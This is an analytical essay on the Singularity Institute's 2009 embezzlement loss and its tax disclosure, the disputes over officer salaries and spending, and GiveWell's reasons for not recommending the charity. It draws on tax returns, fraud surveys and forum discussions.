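In July 2012, two and a half years after the arrest, Muehlhauser argued in the discussion under his reply to Karnofsky that the institute was unusual mainly for admitting the theft. He wrote that thefts of this size only look rare because many charities don't report them. He said he knew of one that had lost more than the institute and told nobody, because donors would have punished it for the theft and given it no credit for honesty. He expected the institute to suffer for disclosing its loss.

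The commenter who was apparently on the board replied that the directors had foreseen this, discussed it at a board meeting and "went ahead and reported it anyway", partly because they didn't want secrets that someone could expose and partly because they felt they owed donors honesty. They also wanted to stop an embezzler who might otherwise move on to another charity.

One reader objected that other charities' dishonesty was no reason to go easy on the institute. Muehlhauser said he hadn't meant that it was. Another reader compared charities to companies that get hacked, saying that the few that admit it look worse than the rest, so later victims keep quiet.

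All this assumes that the institute could have kept quiet. On its tax return, at least, it had no such choice.

### What the tax form asked

Charities had to state on the redesigned Form 990 whether they had discovered a large diversion of assets during the year. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2008) included theft by independent contractors as well as by staff. Charities had to report a diversion for the year they discovered it, so the theft belonged on the 2009 return even if some of the money had gone missing earlier. They had to count the full amount taken, without subtracting anything they had recovered.

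A diversion was large enough to report if it exceeded the lowest of three limits.

| Limit | Amount for the institute in 2009 | The $118,803 loss as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $250,000 | 0.5 |
| 5 percent of gross receipts ($631,794) | $31,590 | 3.8 |
| 5 percent of total assets at year-end (at least about $169,600) | At least about $8,500 | Up to about 14 |

The assets figure is an estimate, and the true total would be higher if the institute owed money. The answer is the same either way, because the lowest limit can't be above $31,590. Even the $51,000 in the police notice would have been enough to require reporting.

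The IRS changed the standard for 2009, according to its *2009 Form 990—Significant Changes* (2010). Associations Now (2014), a magazine for people who run associations, gives the same three limits and applies them to the total of all diversions discovered in the year. A charity therefore couldn't avoid reporting a long theft by treating it as many small ones.

News reports often mentioned only the fixed sum. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED described the rule as covering diversions of more than $250,000, and a presenter on PBS made the same mistake. Anyone who relied on them would conclude that the institute had reported its loss voluntarily, since the loss was less than half that amount.

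The institute came fairly close to not having to answer the question. The question was part of the redesign, but the short form kept its old layout in 2008 and 2009, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2010). The institute filed the short form for 2008, so it would not have had to answer if the theft had come to light that year. The same would have been true in 2009 if its receipts had been about a fifth lower.

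### What the board could choose

The tax rules did not require the institute to call the police or write to its supporters, but it did both in December 2009, before the tax year ended.

If by "reported" the commenter meant listed on the tax return, the board was taking credit for obeying the law. But the point about embezzlers only makes sense for a report to the police, and honesty toward donors fits Vassar's email better than a tax form that most donors would never open. If the commenter meant the police report and the email, the account is fair, though it flatters the board and is one person's memory of a meeting more than two years earlier.

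The decision to go to the police probably determined the others. After the arrest, a notice linking the institute's name to embezzlement was already public, and the tax return would eventually be public too. Writing to supporters in December was both honest and sensible, because it meant they could hear about the theft from Vassar first.

A charity that answered yes had to explain on the form what had happened and what it had done about it, as well as give the amount, but without naming the person responsible. The critic in 2011 asked for the contractor's name, which the IRS told charities to leave off the form.

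It was more reasonable to ask what the institute had changed. One reader suspected in 2012 that some of the damage to its reputation came from telling only part of the story, which left outsiders to guess what had happened and how the institute had responded. The reader acknowledged that there might be legal reasons for this but said nobody had explained them, though another person was fairly sure that someone had.

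### The charities that answered yes

In October 2013 the Washington Post published an analysis of the answers charities had given since 2008. Its reporters, Joe Stephens and Mary Pat Flaherty, found more than 1,000 organizations that had reported significant diversions, according to *Some non-profits found to keep significant losses quiet* (2013), a note from IRE, an association of investigative journalists.

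The losses varied widely. Among the examples KQED printed, the closest to the institute's loss was at the Tides Foundation, which makes grants for social change. It reported that a long-time employee had taken about $45,000 a year for three years by inventing projects and faking invoices and progress reports for them. Marin General Hospital answered yes to the same question because, it said, the organization that used to control it had moved more than $100 million into its own accounts.

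A single total for such different events is a poor measure of ordinary theft. The ten largest cases may have come to more than half a billion dollars. Nonprofit Quarterly argued that the Post's list did not prove widespread mismanagement, and that the real scandal was how many charities had fallen victim to investment scams. The list also contained at least one mistake. KQED removed a local group that had reported stolen checks but said it had lost no money.

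The IRS counted 285 diversions for 2009, worth a total of $170 million, according to the New York State Society of CPAs. The average was almost $600,000, about five times the institute's loss, but a few very large cases could account for most of the total.

The Post's findings are more useful as evidence of how much charities disclose. According to IRE's (2013) record of the investigation, most of the charities left out the amount stolen, and many didn't explain who had taken it or how the charity had responded. The IRS required them to disclose all of this, but neither federal nor state authorities had followed up.

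By that standard the institute did better than most. Its return gave the amount to the dollar and attributed the loss to a contractor. The law required a figure, but the institute still deserves some credit for giving one, because the authorities weren't checking and it would have risked little by being vague.

Stephens didn't think a diversion showed that a charity was badly run. KQED quoted him telling PBS that donors who see one on the form should ask what happened and what the charity has done to prevent another. Reinhart's readers had asked the institute similar questions two years earlier.

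### Was it a large theft?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which yielded 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss in the 210 nonprofit cases with a known loss was $69,000. A quarter of these losses were $15,000 or less, and a quarter were $175,000 or more.

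The institute's loss of $118,803 is well above that median. US prices have risen by about half since 2009, so the loss would be roughly $178,000 in today's money, just inside the top quarter.

The loss was probably even more unusual than that. The investigators chose their largest cases, and organizations with a handful of staff seldom hire investigators. Only 22 percent of all the survey's cases came from organizations with fewer than 100 employees. The typical theft from a small charity may therefore be much smaller than $69,000.

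The loss was large for the institute, at 19 percent of its income in 2009. The investigators' professional guess was that organizations lose about 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year.

ACFE found that employees and managers each accounted for 41 percent of offenders, and owners or executives for another 16 percent. Only 2 percent fell outside these groups, so the survey offers little evidence about contractors. In other respects the institute's case looks ordinary. A lack of internal controls was the main weakness in a third of cases, and a lack of management review in another 18 percent. The median loss was $84,000 where managers regularly reviewed the accounts and $186,000 where they did not, although organizations with regular reviews probably take other precautions too.

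The size of the loss doesn't help explain the conspiracy charge. The median loss was $55,000 when one person stole alone and $125,000 when two people stole together, which is close to the institute's $118,803. But a quarter of lone thieves took $250,000 or more, so a loss the size of the institute's wouldn't be unusual for one person.

The institute's decision to go to the police and its preference for a criminal case were also fairly normal. In ACFE's latest survey, 54 percent of organizations went to the police, down from 69 percent in the 2008 edition, and only 25 percent filed a civil suit. Charities may be more reluctant than businesses to involve the police, though. NYSSCPA, summarizing the Post, says they typically prefer a settlement or restitution because publicity might put off donors.

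The institute had also recovered some of its money by late 2011, whereas 56 percent of the organizations in the survey got nothing back.

### Do embezzlers move from charity to charity?

In ACFE's survey, which covers businesses and governments as well as charities, only 4 percent of offenders had a previous conviction for fraud, and another 6 percent had faced charges without a conviction. If embezzlers typically went from charity to charity, as the commenter on the board had read, most offenders should have a history.

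This doesn't refute the claim, because the result would be the same if earlier victims had kept quiet. Records of discipline at work are a slightly better test, since an employer can dismiss someone without involving the police. About 14 percent of offenders had lost a job or received some other punishment for fraud. A previous employer was involved in fewer than half of those cases, so roughly 6 percent of offenders had a known history at another organization. But a charity that lets someone go quietly may not tell the next employer either.

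Length of service is harder to hide. In the same survey, 44 percent of offenders had worked for the victim for six years or more, and only 10 percent for less than a year. People who stay in one job for six years can't have gone through many charities recently. A contractor or part-time bookkeeper could work for several at once, so the pattern the commenter described may exist among them, but it probably doesn't describe the typical embezzler.

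Even so, a conviction can help the next employer avoid hiring the offender, if the employer checks for a record and acts on it. Half of the organizations in ACFE's survey had checked the offender's criminal record. Of those that had run any background check, 12 percent found a warning sign and hired the person anyway.

### How many charities keep quiet?

The Post's list and the survey both show that thefts as large as the institute's happen regularly, as Muehlhauser claimed. For his claim that many charities hide them, he gave one example and an argument about incentives. The example shows that it happens, and the argument is plausible, although the institute's own donations rose in the year after it told its supporters about the theft.

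The Post's findings only partly support him. They show that charities that admitted a loss often said as little as possible about it. The reporters found these charities because they had answered yes, so the analysis could not count those that had wrongly answered no. It also missed many small charities, which could file a short form that did not include the question.

ACFE comes closer to measuring secrecy. Of the organizations that didn't go to the police, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason, or about one in six of all the organizations in the survey. That is a substantial minority, but the figure covers businesses and governments as well as charities. An organization can also avoid the police and still tell its donors or the IRS. And the survey leaves out thefts that no investigator examined, which would include the best-kept secrets.

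Fortune (2026) reported that no clear data exist on how common fraud is at nonprofits or how they compare with companies. According to Venable's *Preventing Fraud and Embezzlement in Your Nonprofit Organization* (2013), a study cited by the Post found that nonprofits and religious organizations suffered a sixth of all major embezzlements. In ACFE's survey, nonprofits make up 10 percent of cases. Neither figure measures how common fraud is at nonprofits, because neither accounts for how many nonprofits there are.

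More tax returns wouldn't show what share of large thefts charities report. The 285 diversions the IRS counted for 2009 could mean 570 in all, if charities report half of their large thefts, or 2,850, if they report a tenth. To find out, someone would have to examine the books of a random sample of charities, including those that had answered no.

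## The dispute over salaries and spending

In 2009 the institute paid Yudkowsky and Vassar a combined $147,633, more than the contractor took. Readers of *SIAI Fundraising* argued at length about that pay, but part of the argument was about a payment that never happened.

### Officer pay in the returns

From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Readers of its tax returns might have assumed that these grants went to outside researchers. According to *SIAI*, the institute also stated on the returns that it used no public funds for the grants because Yudkowsky was an officer. Presumably a private backer had set the money aside for him.

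The returns from 2006 onward report officers' pay as salary. The total jumped that year, when the large donations began, and then fell steadily. Reinhart saw the decline as a sign of careful management, but it could also mean that there were fewer officers, or that some of them worked only part of the year. He noted in his draft that his chart didn't yet allow for length of service.

By Reinhart's calculation, Yudkowsky's pay rose 20 percent in 2008 and 7.8 percent in 2009, when the return lists it as $95,550. If those figures are right, he went from about $73,900 in 2007 to about $88,600 in 2008, the only year from 2002 to 2009 when the institute spent more than it took in.

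The 2009 return lists $52,083 for Vassar. In February 2011 the staff gave Karnofsky round figures for the full-time employees: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Anna Salamon, a researcher. Murray and two researchers got room, board and $1,500 a month.

After falling, officers' pay rose by 46 percent in 2011, according to ProPublica, and the institute began to report wages for other staff.

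| Year | Officers' pay | Other wages | Both as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $201,200 | $0 | 31% |
| 2011 | $293,547 | $27,083 | 34% |
| 2012 | $239,592 | $188,729 | 33% |
| 2013 | $221,132 | $80,257 | 43% |

The share went up in 2013 because total spending almost halved after the institute sold the Summit. Pay itself fell by 30 percent.

ProPublica's summaries first list pay by name for 2014, when Yudkowsky earned $103,120 and Muehlhauser $67,000, excluding benefits. Yudkowsky had said around 2013 that the institute had never paid anyone more than $99,000 in a year, which is compatible with these later figures.

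### The false figure of $180,000

Reinhart's draft originally said that Yudkowsky had received another $83,934 in 2009 for finishing the Sequences, his long series of essays on Less Wrong. Together with the $95,550, that made $179,484, or 28 percent of everything the institute took in.

The mistake is easy to make, because Form 990 lists officers' pay in one part and the cost of each program in another. In one program entry on its 2009 return, the institute reported that Yudkowsky had finished the essays and was turning them into a book, at a cost of $83,934. The main cost of writing essays is the writer's salary, so the $83,934 was almost certainly most of the $95,550, listed a second time under the program it paid for.

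The 2014 return, which the website Civic Intelligence reproduces, assigns $122,001 of the officers' pay to programs and the other $62,804 to management and fundraising. Because the program share is already part of the officers' pay, adding it again would overstate what they earned by two thirds.

One reader, who had donated before, called the supposed bonus the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Another found $180,000 "ludicrous" and said that giving the institute a dollar was like giving 28 cents to someone who already earned that much. A third replied that this would be true only if the institute spent new money in the same proportions as old money, which it surely didn't. That is right, since a salary doesn't go up whenever somebody sends in a donation. (With the correct figure, the 28 cents would have been 15.)

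Yudkowsky wrote that he had received only his standard salary. Reinhart corrected the draft on the day he posted it, explained which two entries he had added together, and apologized. Yudkowsky told him the apology was unnecessary.

Yudkowsky then awarded a point to everyone who had been surprised by the figure and took one away from anyone who had claimed not to be. One reader had found it plausible because a charity with a large income and few staff must pay high salaries, and this was part of the reason the reader had never donated. The reader gave $10 as a penance.

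About two years later, another commenter read the same return and made the same error, guessing that Yudkowsky had "probably" received a good part of the $83,934 as well. Yudkowsky was less patient this time and told the commenter not to make things up.

### A thirteenth month of pay

Yudkowsky also thought that $95,550 was too high, and about $84,000 sounded right to him. He recalled that the payroll company, Paychex, had put his January 2010 salary into the 2009 tax year. He later explained that Paychex had paid him on 31 December instead of 1 January, which mattered because wages count toward the year in which the employee receives them. Someone who later joined the institute remembered discussing the error with Willey.

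The numbers don't quite match his memory. Thirteen months at $84,000 a year comes to $91,000, which is $4,550 less than $95,550. Spread over thirteen months, $95,550 is $7,350 a month, or $88,200 a year.

His figure of $84,000 isn't strong evidence, though, because he was responding to Reinhart's $83,934 when he said it sounded right. He may also have forgotten a small raise, since $88,200 is exactly 5 percent more than $84,000.

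Otherwise the evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky. A thirteenth month of pay would make a constant salary appear to rise by 8.3 percent, and Reinhart found a rise of 7.8 percent. This implies a 2008 salary within about $450 of $88,200. But an ordinary raise would look much the same, and Yudkowsky appears to have commented that the rates of increase in the draft sounded about right. He later told Reinhart that his salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, which is hard to reconcile with that comment.

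An error at the payroll company might have affected Vassar too, but his pay of $52,083 doesn't show whether it did. That amount equals ten months' pay at $62,500 a year, which would make sense for someone who started early in 2009, but it also equals twelve and a half months' pay at $50,000 a year.

Reinhart pointed out that, if Yudkowsky was right, the 2010 return should show a month less pay. Eleven months' pay at $88,200 a year is $80,850, close to the $80,000 figure that the staff gave Karnofsky, but they were using round numbers. The 2010 total for all officers can't settle the question without a breakdown. The pay listed for Yudkowsky on that return would be a better test, unless the company paid him early again the following year.

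A payroll error is still the most likely explanation. It would mean only that Yudkowsky received a month's pay one day early.

### Is a programmer the right comparison?

Reinhart had expected Yudkowsky to earn $70,000, his guess at a programmer's salary with a discount for working at a charity. He found the real figure slightly high but acceptable, since he thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer.

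This argument assumes that a charity should pay close to what its staff could earn elsewhere, which is reasonable if it wants to keep them. It also assumes that Yudkowsky could have earned a programmer's salary, and nobody offered much evidence for that. He had once started a programming language, Flare, but dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem to solve. In early 2011 he was writing two books about rationality.

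One commenter suggested comparing him instead with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers. Their work is closer to what he was doing, and most of them probably earn less than Bay Area programmers.

A defender of the salary argued that AI researchers are a special case because bad ones are worthless, those who are good but not good enough will get everyone killed, and those who are good enough are priceless. This argument would justify almost any salary for a researcher in the last group, but a donor couldn't use it to tell which group Yudkowsky belonged to.

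Others tried to work out what the money was worth to him. One reader assumed that salary made up three quarters of the $95,550 and benefits the rest, subtracted taxes, and calculated that $49,957 was left to live on. The reader and his wife, who were frugal, spent $35,000 a year in a city where rents were half those in Redwood City, near where the institute's staff lived. He thought the difference in rent explained the gap of roughly $15,000.

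That estimate of Yudkowsky's income is probably too low. The 2014 return lists his benefits separately, and they made up only 9 percent of the total. If the 2009 return also listed benefits separately, the whole $95,550 was salary. The comparison still shows how much of a salary that looks generous elsewhere could go to rent.

### Comfort and sacrifice

When a reader asked Yudkowsky what he spent his money on, he said a large air-conditioned home and healthy food for two people. He spent about as much as he earned and wasn't saving for retirement. A small donor then asked a more personal question about his household. Yudkowsky replied that his salary was his own and that he would not answer further such questions.

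He was right that donors have no say in what groceries an employee buys. They can still reasonably ask whether the institute needed to pay so much. His list of expenses suggests one possible answer, which is that a charity should pay its most important researcher enough to live comfortably and concentrate on the work. He didn't make that argument in the thread, but a critic anticipated it and said it wouldn't be convincing.

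The critic's own argument went roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky says that extra money for the institute could help decide whether humanity has a wonderful future or dies out.
2. He asks other people to give up a substantial part of their income for this reason.
3. He could contribute too, simply by accepting a lower salary.
4. If he believes what he says, he should therefore live more cheaply and leave the rest to the institute.

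The third step is correct. Taking a pay cut is slightly better for a charity than donating the same amount, because the charity also saves its share of the payroll tax. But the conclusion follows only if he would work just as well on less money. If a smaller home made him even a little less productive, or more likely to leave, the institute could lose more than it saved.

One defender argued that giving back $10,000 would hurt Yudkowsky much more than it would help the institute, especially since he already worked 60 hours a week. That argument underestimates what $10,000 could buy the institute, since it would have covered more than six months of a fellow's stipend or more than a quarter of Salamon's salary.

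Salamon's salary is also the best evidence against the idea that researchers in the Bay Area needed $80,000 to do good work, since she earned less than half that at the same institute. She may have had lower expenses or been willing to accept more hardship, so this doesn't prove that Yudkowsky could have managed on the same amount. But it makes the critic's position more reasonable than some of the replies suggested.

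Yudkowsky had already said that he spent about as much as he earned, but another defender believed that he was saving his salary so that he could continue the research if the institute collapsed.

The argument is a better reason to doubt his sincerity than to think the institute overpaid him. People often fail to live up to beliefs they really hold, and donors mainly need to know whether the institute could have got the same work for less money.

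### Half pay for half time

Another critic proposed that the institute put Yudkowsky, and possibly Vassar, on half time and half pay. They would spend the rest of the week in ordinary jobs unrelated to the future of AI, where an outside employer would test their skills and decide what those skills were worth.

The critic worried about people who build comfortable positions inside an organization and are good at little besides office politics. The critic argued that companies try to avoid depending on a single supplier and should be just as careful about depending on a single employee. The prospect of a test might also make Yudkowsky produce more, and practical experience might improve his ideas.

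The strongest reply was that the test would measure the wrong thing. If a bored chief executive who could earn millions agreed to replace Yudkowsky for half his salary, the institute would be getting a bargain by the critic's standard, but that would be no reason to think the world was much safer. Similarly, Yudkowsky could be a mediocre programmer and a brilliant theorist, or the reverse.

The practical objections were that splitting the week makes it harder to concentrate on a difficult problem and that Yudkowsky might quit. The critic replied that people can switch between jobs from one day to the next without much trouble and that the institute would have about $40,000 a year to make up for the lost work.

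A commenter compared firing Yudkowsky to Nirvana firing Kurt Cobain, since most of the donors and attention would follow him. This is a good reason to think he was worth his salary, even for someone who doubted the research. But it also supports the critic's worry about dependence, because a board that needs to keep an employee is in a poor position to refuse him a raise.

Another reader thought the board should employ Yudkowsky and Vassar full time and keep evaluating their work, as any other organization would. That seems much more sensible than sending them out to write software. The difficulty is that by spring 2011 they were two of the board's five members.

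### The cost of the Bay Area

Reinhart suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper, partly because he thought researchers would have to accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere, or none at all.

The critic who wanted Yudkowsky to take less pay agreed, arguing that the institute didn't develop software, that most of its staff weren't computer scientists, and that the Summit could stay in the area without the office. The critic also said Facebook had stayed in Massachusetts until 2011, but it had moved to California in 2004, so the example supports the other side.

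Gwern thought large donors wanted to meet people in person. He had a better example in GiveWell, which had tried working from Mumbai, where living costs were far lower, but still kept its office in New York. He had at first been a little disgusted by the cost of the Wikimedia Foundation's move to San Francisco, and he still thought the foundation wasted much of the money it raised afterward, but he accepted that the move had worked.

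The possible savings were fairly small. The four full-time salaries that the staff listed for Karnofsky add up to $226,000. If moving had let the institute cut them all by a quarter, it would have saved $56,500 a year, less than a quarter of what Thiel alone had given the previous year. Even a modest chance of losing his donations would have outweighed the savings.

The case for moving the visiting fellows was stronger, because they lived in housing the institute provided and had less need to meet donors. One commenter had heard that the program was going to Bali for a while, but another had last heard that it wasn't.

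### The legal test

Under US law, a charity may pay the people who run it only a reasonable amount, meaning no more than similar organizations, including businesses, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Anything above that is an "excess benefit," which the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2012) explain in an appendix. The recipient must repay the excess with interest and owes a tax of 25 percent of it, which rises to 200 percent if they don't repay it in time. Directors who knowingly approved it can also owe a tax.

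The test settles some of the readers' arguments, at least legally. The comparison is based on the work someone does for the charity, so a programmer's salary would be relevant only if Yudkowsky's work was like a programmer's. Local pay levels also matter, which helps justify higher salaries in the Bay Area. The law doesn't require people who ask others to make sacrifices to make them too.

A board can protect itself by following a set procedure. Directors with no personal interest in the decision must approve the pay in advance, using data on what comparable organizations pay. For a charity with annual receipts under $1 million, such as the institute in 2009, three comparable organizations in the same or similar communities are enough. The board must also keep a record of:

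- the terms it approved and the date
- who was present for the discussion and who voted
- the data it used and where they came from
- what any director with a conflict of interest did

The board has to write this down by its next meeting or within 60 days of the decision, whichever is later. The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has good evidence to the contrary. A board that skips these steps loses that protection, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

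Yudkowsky and Vassar could not have taken part in decisions about their own pay under this procedure. They also could not have approved each other's pay, because doing so counts as a conflict of interest under the rules.

According to the 2014 return, the board followed all three steps: approval by directors without a conflict, comparable data, and records made at the time. The wording is almost identical to that of MIRI's undated *Compensation Policy*, including the definitions of an officer and a key employee. Neither document lists the organizations the board used for comparison or what they paid.

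The institute could have adopted the policy at any time before it filed the 2014 return in October 2015. Reinhart, who had read the returns up to 2009, wrote in his draft that they didn't indicate how the institute reviewed performance or adjusted salaries. So it isn't clear that the board had the legal protection in 2009, the year people were arguing about.

Yudkowsky's pay would probably have passed the test anyway. Civic Intelligence, which also compares charities' tax returns, puts his total 2014 pay of $113,371 at the 75th percentile for the best-paid officer at charities with revenue of $1 million to $5 million. That is high but not extraordinary, and the comparison doesn't seem to adjust for the cost of living. The comparison is also only a rough guide to 2009, when the institute was smaller and paid him less.

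### Fellows, AI research and the Summit

Yudkowsky's pay got most of the attention, but the visiting fellows program cost about twice as much, at $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. That happened to equal the salary that had shocked Reinhart's readers.

Much of this went on housing and food, including apartments in Berkeley. If only Murray and the two researchers received the $1,500 stipend, as Karnofsky's notes say at one point, that left about $10,500 a month for everything else. (Another line in the same notes gives the stipend to every fellow.)

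Room and board can be a cheap way to employ people in an expensive area, though giving young people free apartments to think about the future sounds easy to criticize. The visiting fellows program also helped the institute find staff. Peter de Blanc, for instance, was a visiting fellow in 2009 and a research fellow by early 2011.

The staff told Karnofsky that the program had almost paid for itself in donations. They didn't say how they had worked this out, and some of the fellows might have donated, or persuaded others to, without the program. The program in that form was due to end in March 2011, with a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow.

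The institute helped to fund OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI. In 2009 Goertzel was the institute's director of research and spoke at the Summit about virtual pets and robot children as steps toward a beneficial AI.

This is hard to reconcile with what the staff told Karnofsky less than two years later. They said that publishing knowledge generally useful for building such machines could be dangerous and work directly against the institute's mission. An open-source project publishes that kind of knowledge. The institute may have hoped to make Goertzel's work safer by taking part in it, or it may have changed its mind. When Karnofsky asked for a full list of its activities, the staff didn't mention Goertzel or OpenCog.

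For donors, the risk that a project speeds up dangerous technology is arguably a more serious concern than a salary that was $10,000 too high, because such a project could do harm even if it is cheap.

The Summit was easier to defend. Reinhart joked that he didn't know how much the institute spent on "food and fancy tablecloths" and didn't think he cared, because the conference was growing and covering its costs. He said its online recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people. Magazines such as Time and Popular Science also covered the conference.

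Coverage doesn't necessarily make AI safer, and a talk about emerging technologies might make someone want to build an AI faster. But the later returns strengthen the financial case for the Summit. The institute's program income, which had come from the Summit, rose from $158,891 in 2010 to $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. The institute also reported $698,130 from sales of assets across 2012 and 2013. ProPublica's summary doesn't list the assets, but the institute sold the Summit in December 2012, so much of this money probably came from that sale. If so, the sale brought in more than the institute had spent on everything in 2010.

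## What GiveWell concluded about giving to the institute

Reinhart and his readers argued mostly about money the institute had already spent, while Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked, on and off for two years, what it would do with new donations. In May 2012 he advised donors not to give to it for the time being.

### An early no

People had asked GiveWell several times about the value of donating to the institute, and Karnofsky first answered publicly in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and found it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He had read two blogs and talked to Vassar, and he said he might change his mind in either direction.

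Some readers objected that, because human extinction would be so terrible, even a small reduction in the risk would do more good than any charity for people alive today. Karnofsky accepted the logic but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and a reason to support a particular charity. The arguments he had heard would sound equally good whatever the charity's plan and whoever carried it out.

He compared giving on such grounds to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward that the victim can't quite rule out. He objected because he had no estimate he could trust for the institute, not because the chance of success was small. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death on average, if he trusted the estimate.

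Nick Beckstead, one of the commenters, replied that a donor needs only a minimum, not an exact figure. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, though he admitted he couldn't show it. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't put any minimum on the institute's chance of success, and that someone confident it exceeded 0.01 percent should reach a different conclusion. The argument therefore depended on evidence about the institute itself, which Karnofsky went looking for.

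### What would more money buy?

Charity evaluators use "room for more funding" to mean what a charity could do with extra donations that it can't already do. Even an excellent charity can have none. In early 2011 the institute was taking in at least as much as it spent. If it could already pay for everything it planned to do, another $50,000 would only have added to its savings.

When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, Murray and his colleagues said they had no immediate plans for it. They mentioned three possible uses:

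- Vassar's "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects like nutrition. It needed money but might not be part of the institute.
- Better living and working space.
- A project to build a safe AI, which could cost several million dollars a year once the institute had the right team and had laid the groundwork.

They also liked to have a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire.

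Karnofsky concluded that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He still wondered whether to call it a "hold", meaning that current donors should continue but others shouldn't start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He didn't decide in the interview, but said he was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and its approach.

He wanted to see the staff do something that many people had tried and few had managed. Patents, publications or a commercial product would have counted, and he suggested speech recognition or translation software as harmless things to work on. The staff replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, and had little to show so far partly because they had changed direction so often. They agreed that it was fair for an outsider to wait for results. They also agreed with him about Pascal's Mugging, and said they didn't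 use that argument themselves, though other people might use it on the institute's behalf.

The interview disappointed several readers in the Less Wrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*. One was surprised that the institute had no definite plan for using more money and worried that this would put GiveWell off, so the money would never come. Another thought the answers sounded unprepared. A third said the lack of a plan was one reason they had donated only once, giving £10. This reader blamed the institute's secrecy for leaving donors with "absolutely no idea what the actual effect of donation is."

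One reader defended the staff for being honest, arguing that a health charity can buy more vaccines, but a research group has to wait for the right person and then needs the money at once. This is a good argument for a reserve, and Reinhart made a similar one. But as another reader replied, the institute had to make that case itself. It could have said what earlier visiting fellows had achieved and that there were others it would hire with more money.

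### Did the interview represent the institute?

During a fundraiser at the end of 2011, a reader advised potential donors to look at the interview first. Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers were "problematic" and didn't represent the institute's positions well. He added that the interview was old and that the institute had since published a strategic plan and a list of projects that donations would support.

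Helm went further, calling it "a complete lie" to describe the conversation as an interview with the institute. He said Murray ran a program for students and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky answered that he had asked Vassar for someone suitable to meet, and that Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. He added that Murray, Willey and Vassar had all sent corrections to the notes afterward. Helm thanked him and said he hadn't known any of this.

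A donor in 2011 could reasonably take the answers as the institute's own, because its president had chosen Murray and then corrected the notes. Muehlhauser may still have been right that Murray was a poor choice.

The newer list of projects didn't fully solve the problem either. One reader pointed out that the first item, the next Summit, paid for itself, so an extra dollar wouldn't affect whether it took place. The second was a new website, and another reader thought dozens of people on Less Wrong could probably help build one for free. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote in a comment for GiveWell that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but hadn't shown any interest in explaining how.

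### A donor's view

The staff had told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and found none. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records their phone call on 10 May and several weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

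Despite his large donations, Tallinn said he had only limited knowledge of the institute's research. He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to develop practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it started to misbehave.

Tallinn said of the institute's funding, "It does seem like they have enough funding for what they're doing now." If there were more, he said, the obvious thing would be to work out how to expand the search for answers. Tallinn had good reason to want others to give, so his remarks are better evidence than Murray's answers that the institute had little immediate use for extra donations in the spring of 2011. They also make it harder to blame those answers on Murray alone.

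Karnofsky repeated his suggestion that the institute produce something commercially useful. Tallinn compared this to asking people seeking a cure for a terminal disease to make sure it has other applications too. The comparison is only partly fair, because Karnofsky mainly wanted a test of whether the researchers were any good. Tallinn had been programming for most of his life and vouched for their intelligence, but a donor who didn't know them had only his word for it.

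Most of the emails were about AI. Tallinn didn't persuade Karnofsky, who by mid-May was saying that the institute had chosen "a particularly unhelpful subset" of the questions worth discussing. Karnofsky would change his mind if someone convinced him on the substance, or if he saw broad agreement among people who ought to know more about it than he did.

Muehlhauser was impressed by Karnofsky's rigor. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, another Less Wrong discussion, he commented that charities like the institute would have to become more effective and transparent before they could expect evaluators to rate them. He was helping the institute become both.

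### The case against the organization

GiveWell had meanwhile started GiveWell Labs, which would consider any kind of charity, so the institute was no longer outside its scope. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still didn't plan to recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with that conclusion, but the arguments were his own.

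Some of them were about AI. He thought that a powerful AI acting on its own goals would be extremely dangerous, however carefully people designed those goals. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind, a "tool" that would only give people information, as Google Maps does. He also thought the institute's picture of the future relied on so many assumptions that its theories would most likely turn out to be irrelevant.

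The rest of his case was about the institute as an organization. A charity that hands out bed nets can point to what bed nets have done before, but the institute was attempting something new, so he felt he had to judge the people. He listed six problems, and Muehlhauser replied to each in July.

Karnofsky saw the institute's weak arguments as a sign of poor general competence, since one of its goals was to warn people about AI. It had published a great deal, and he had read much of it without finding a clear answer to his main objections. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments weren't as clear or concise as he would like. He also said there were too many possible objections to answer them all, and that other experts each thought the institute had ignored a different "obvious" solution.

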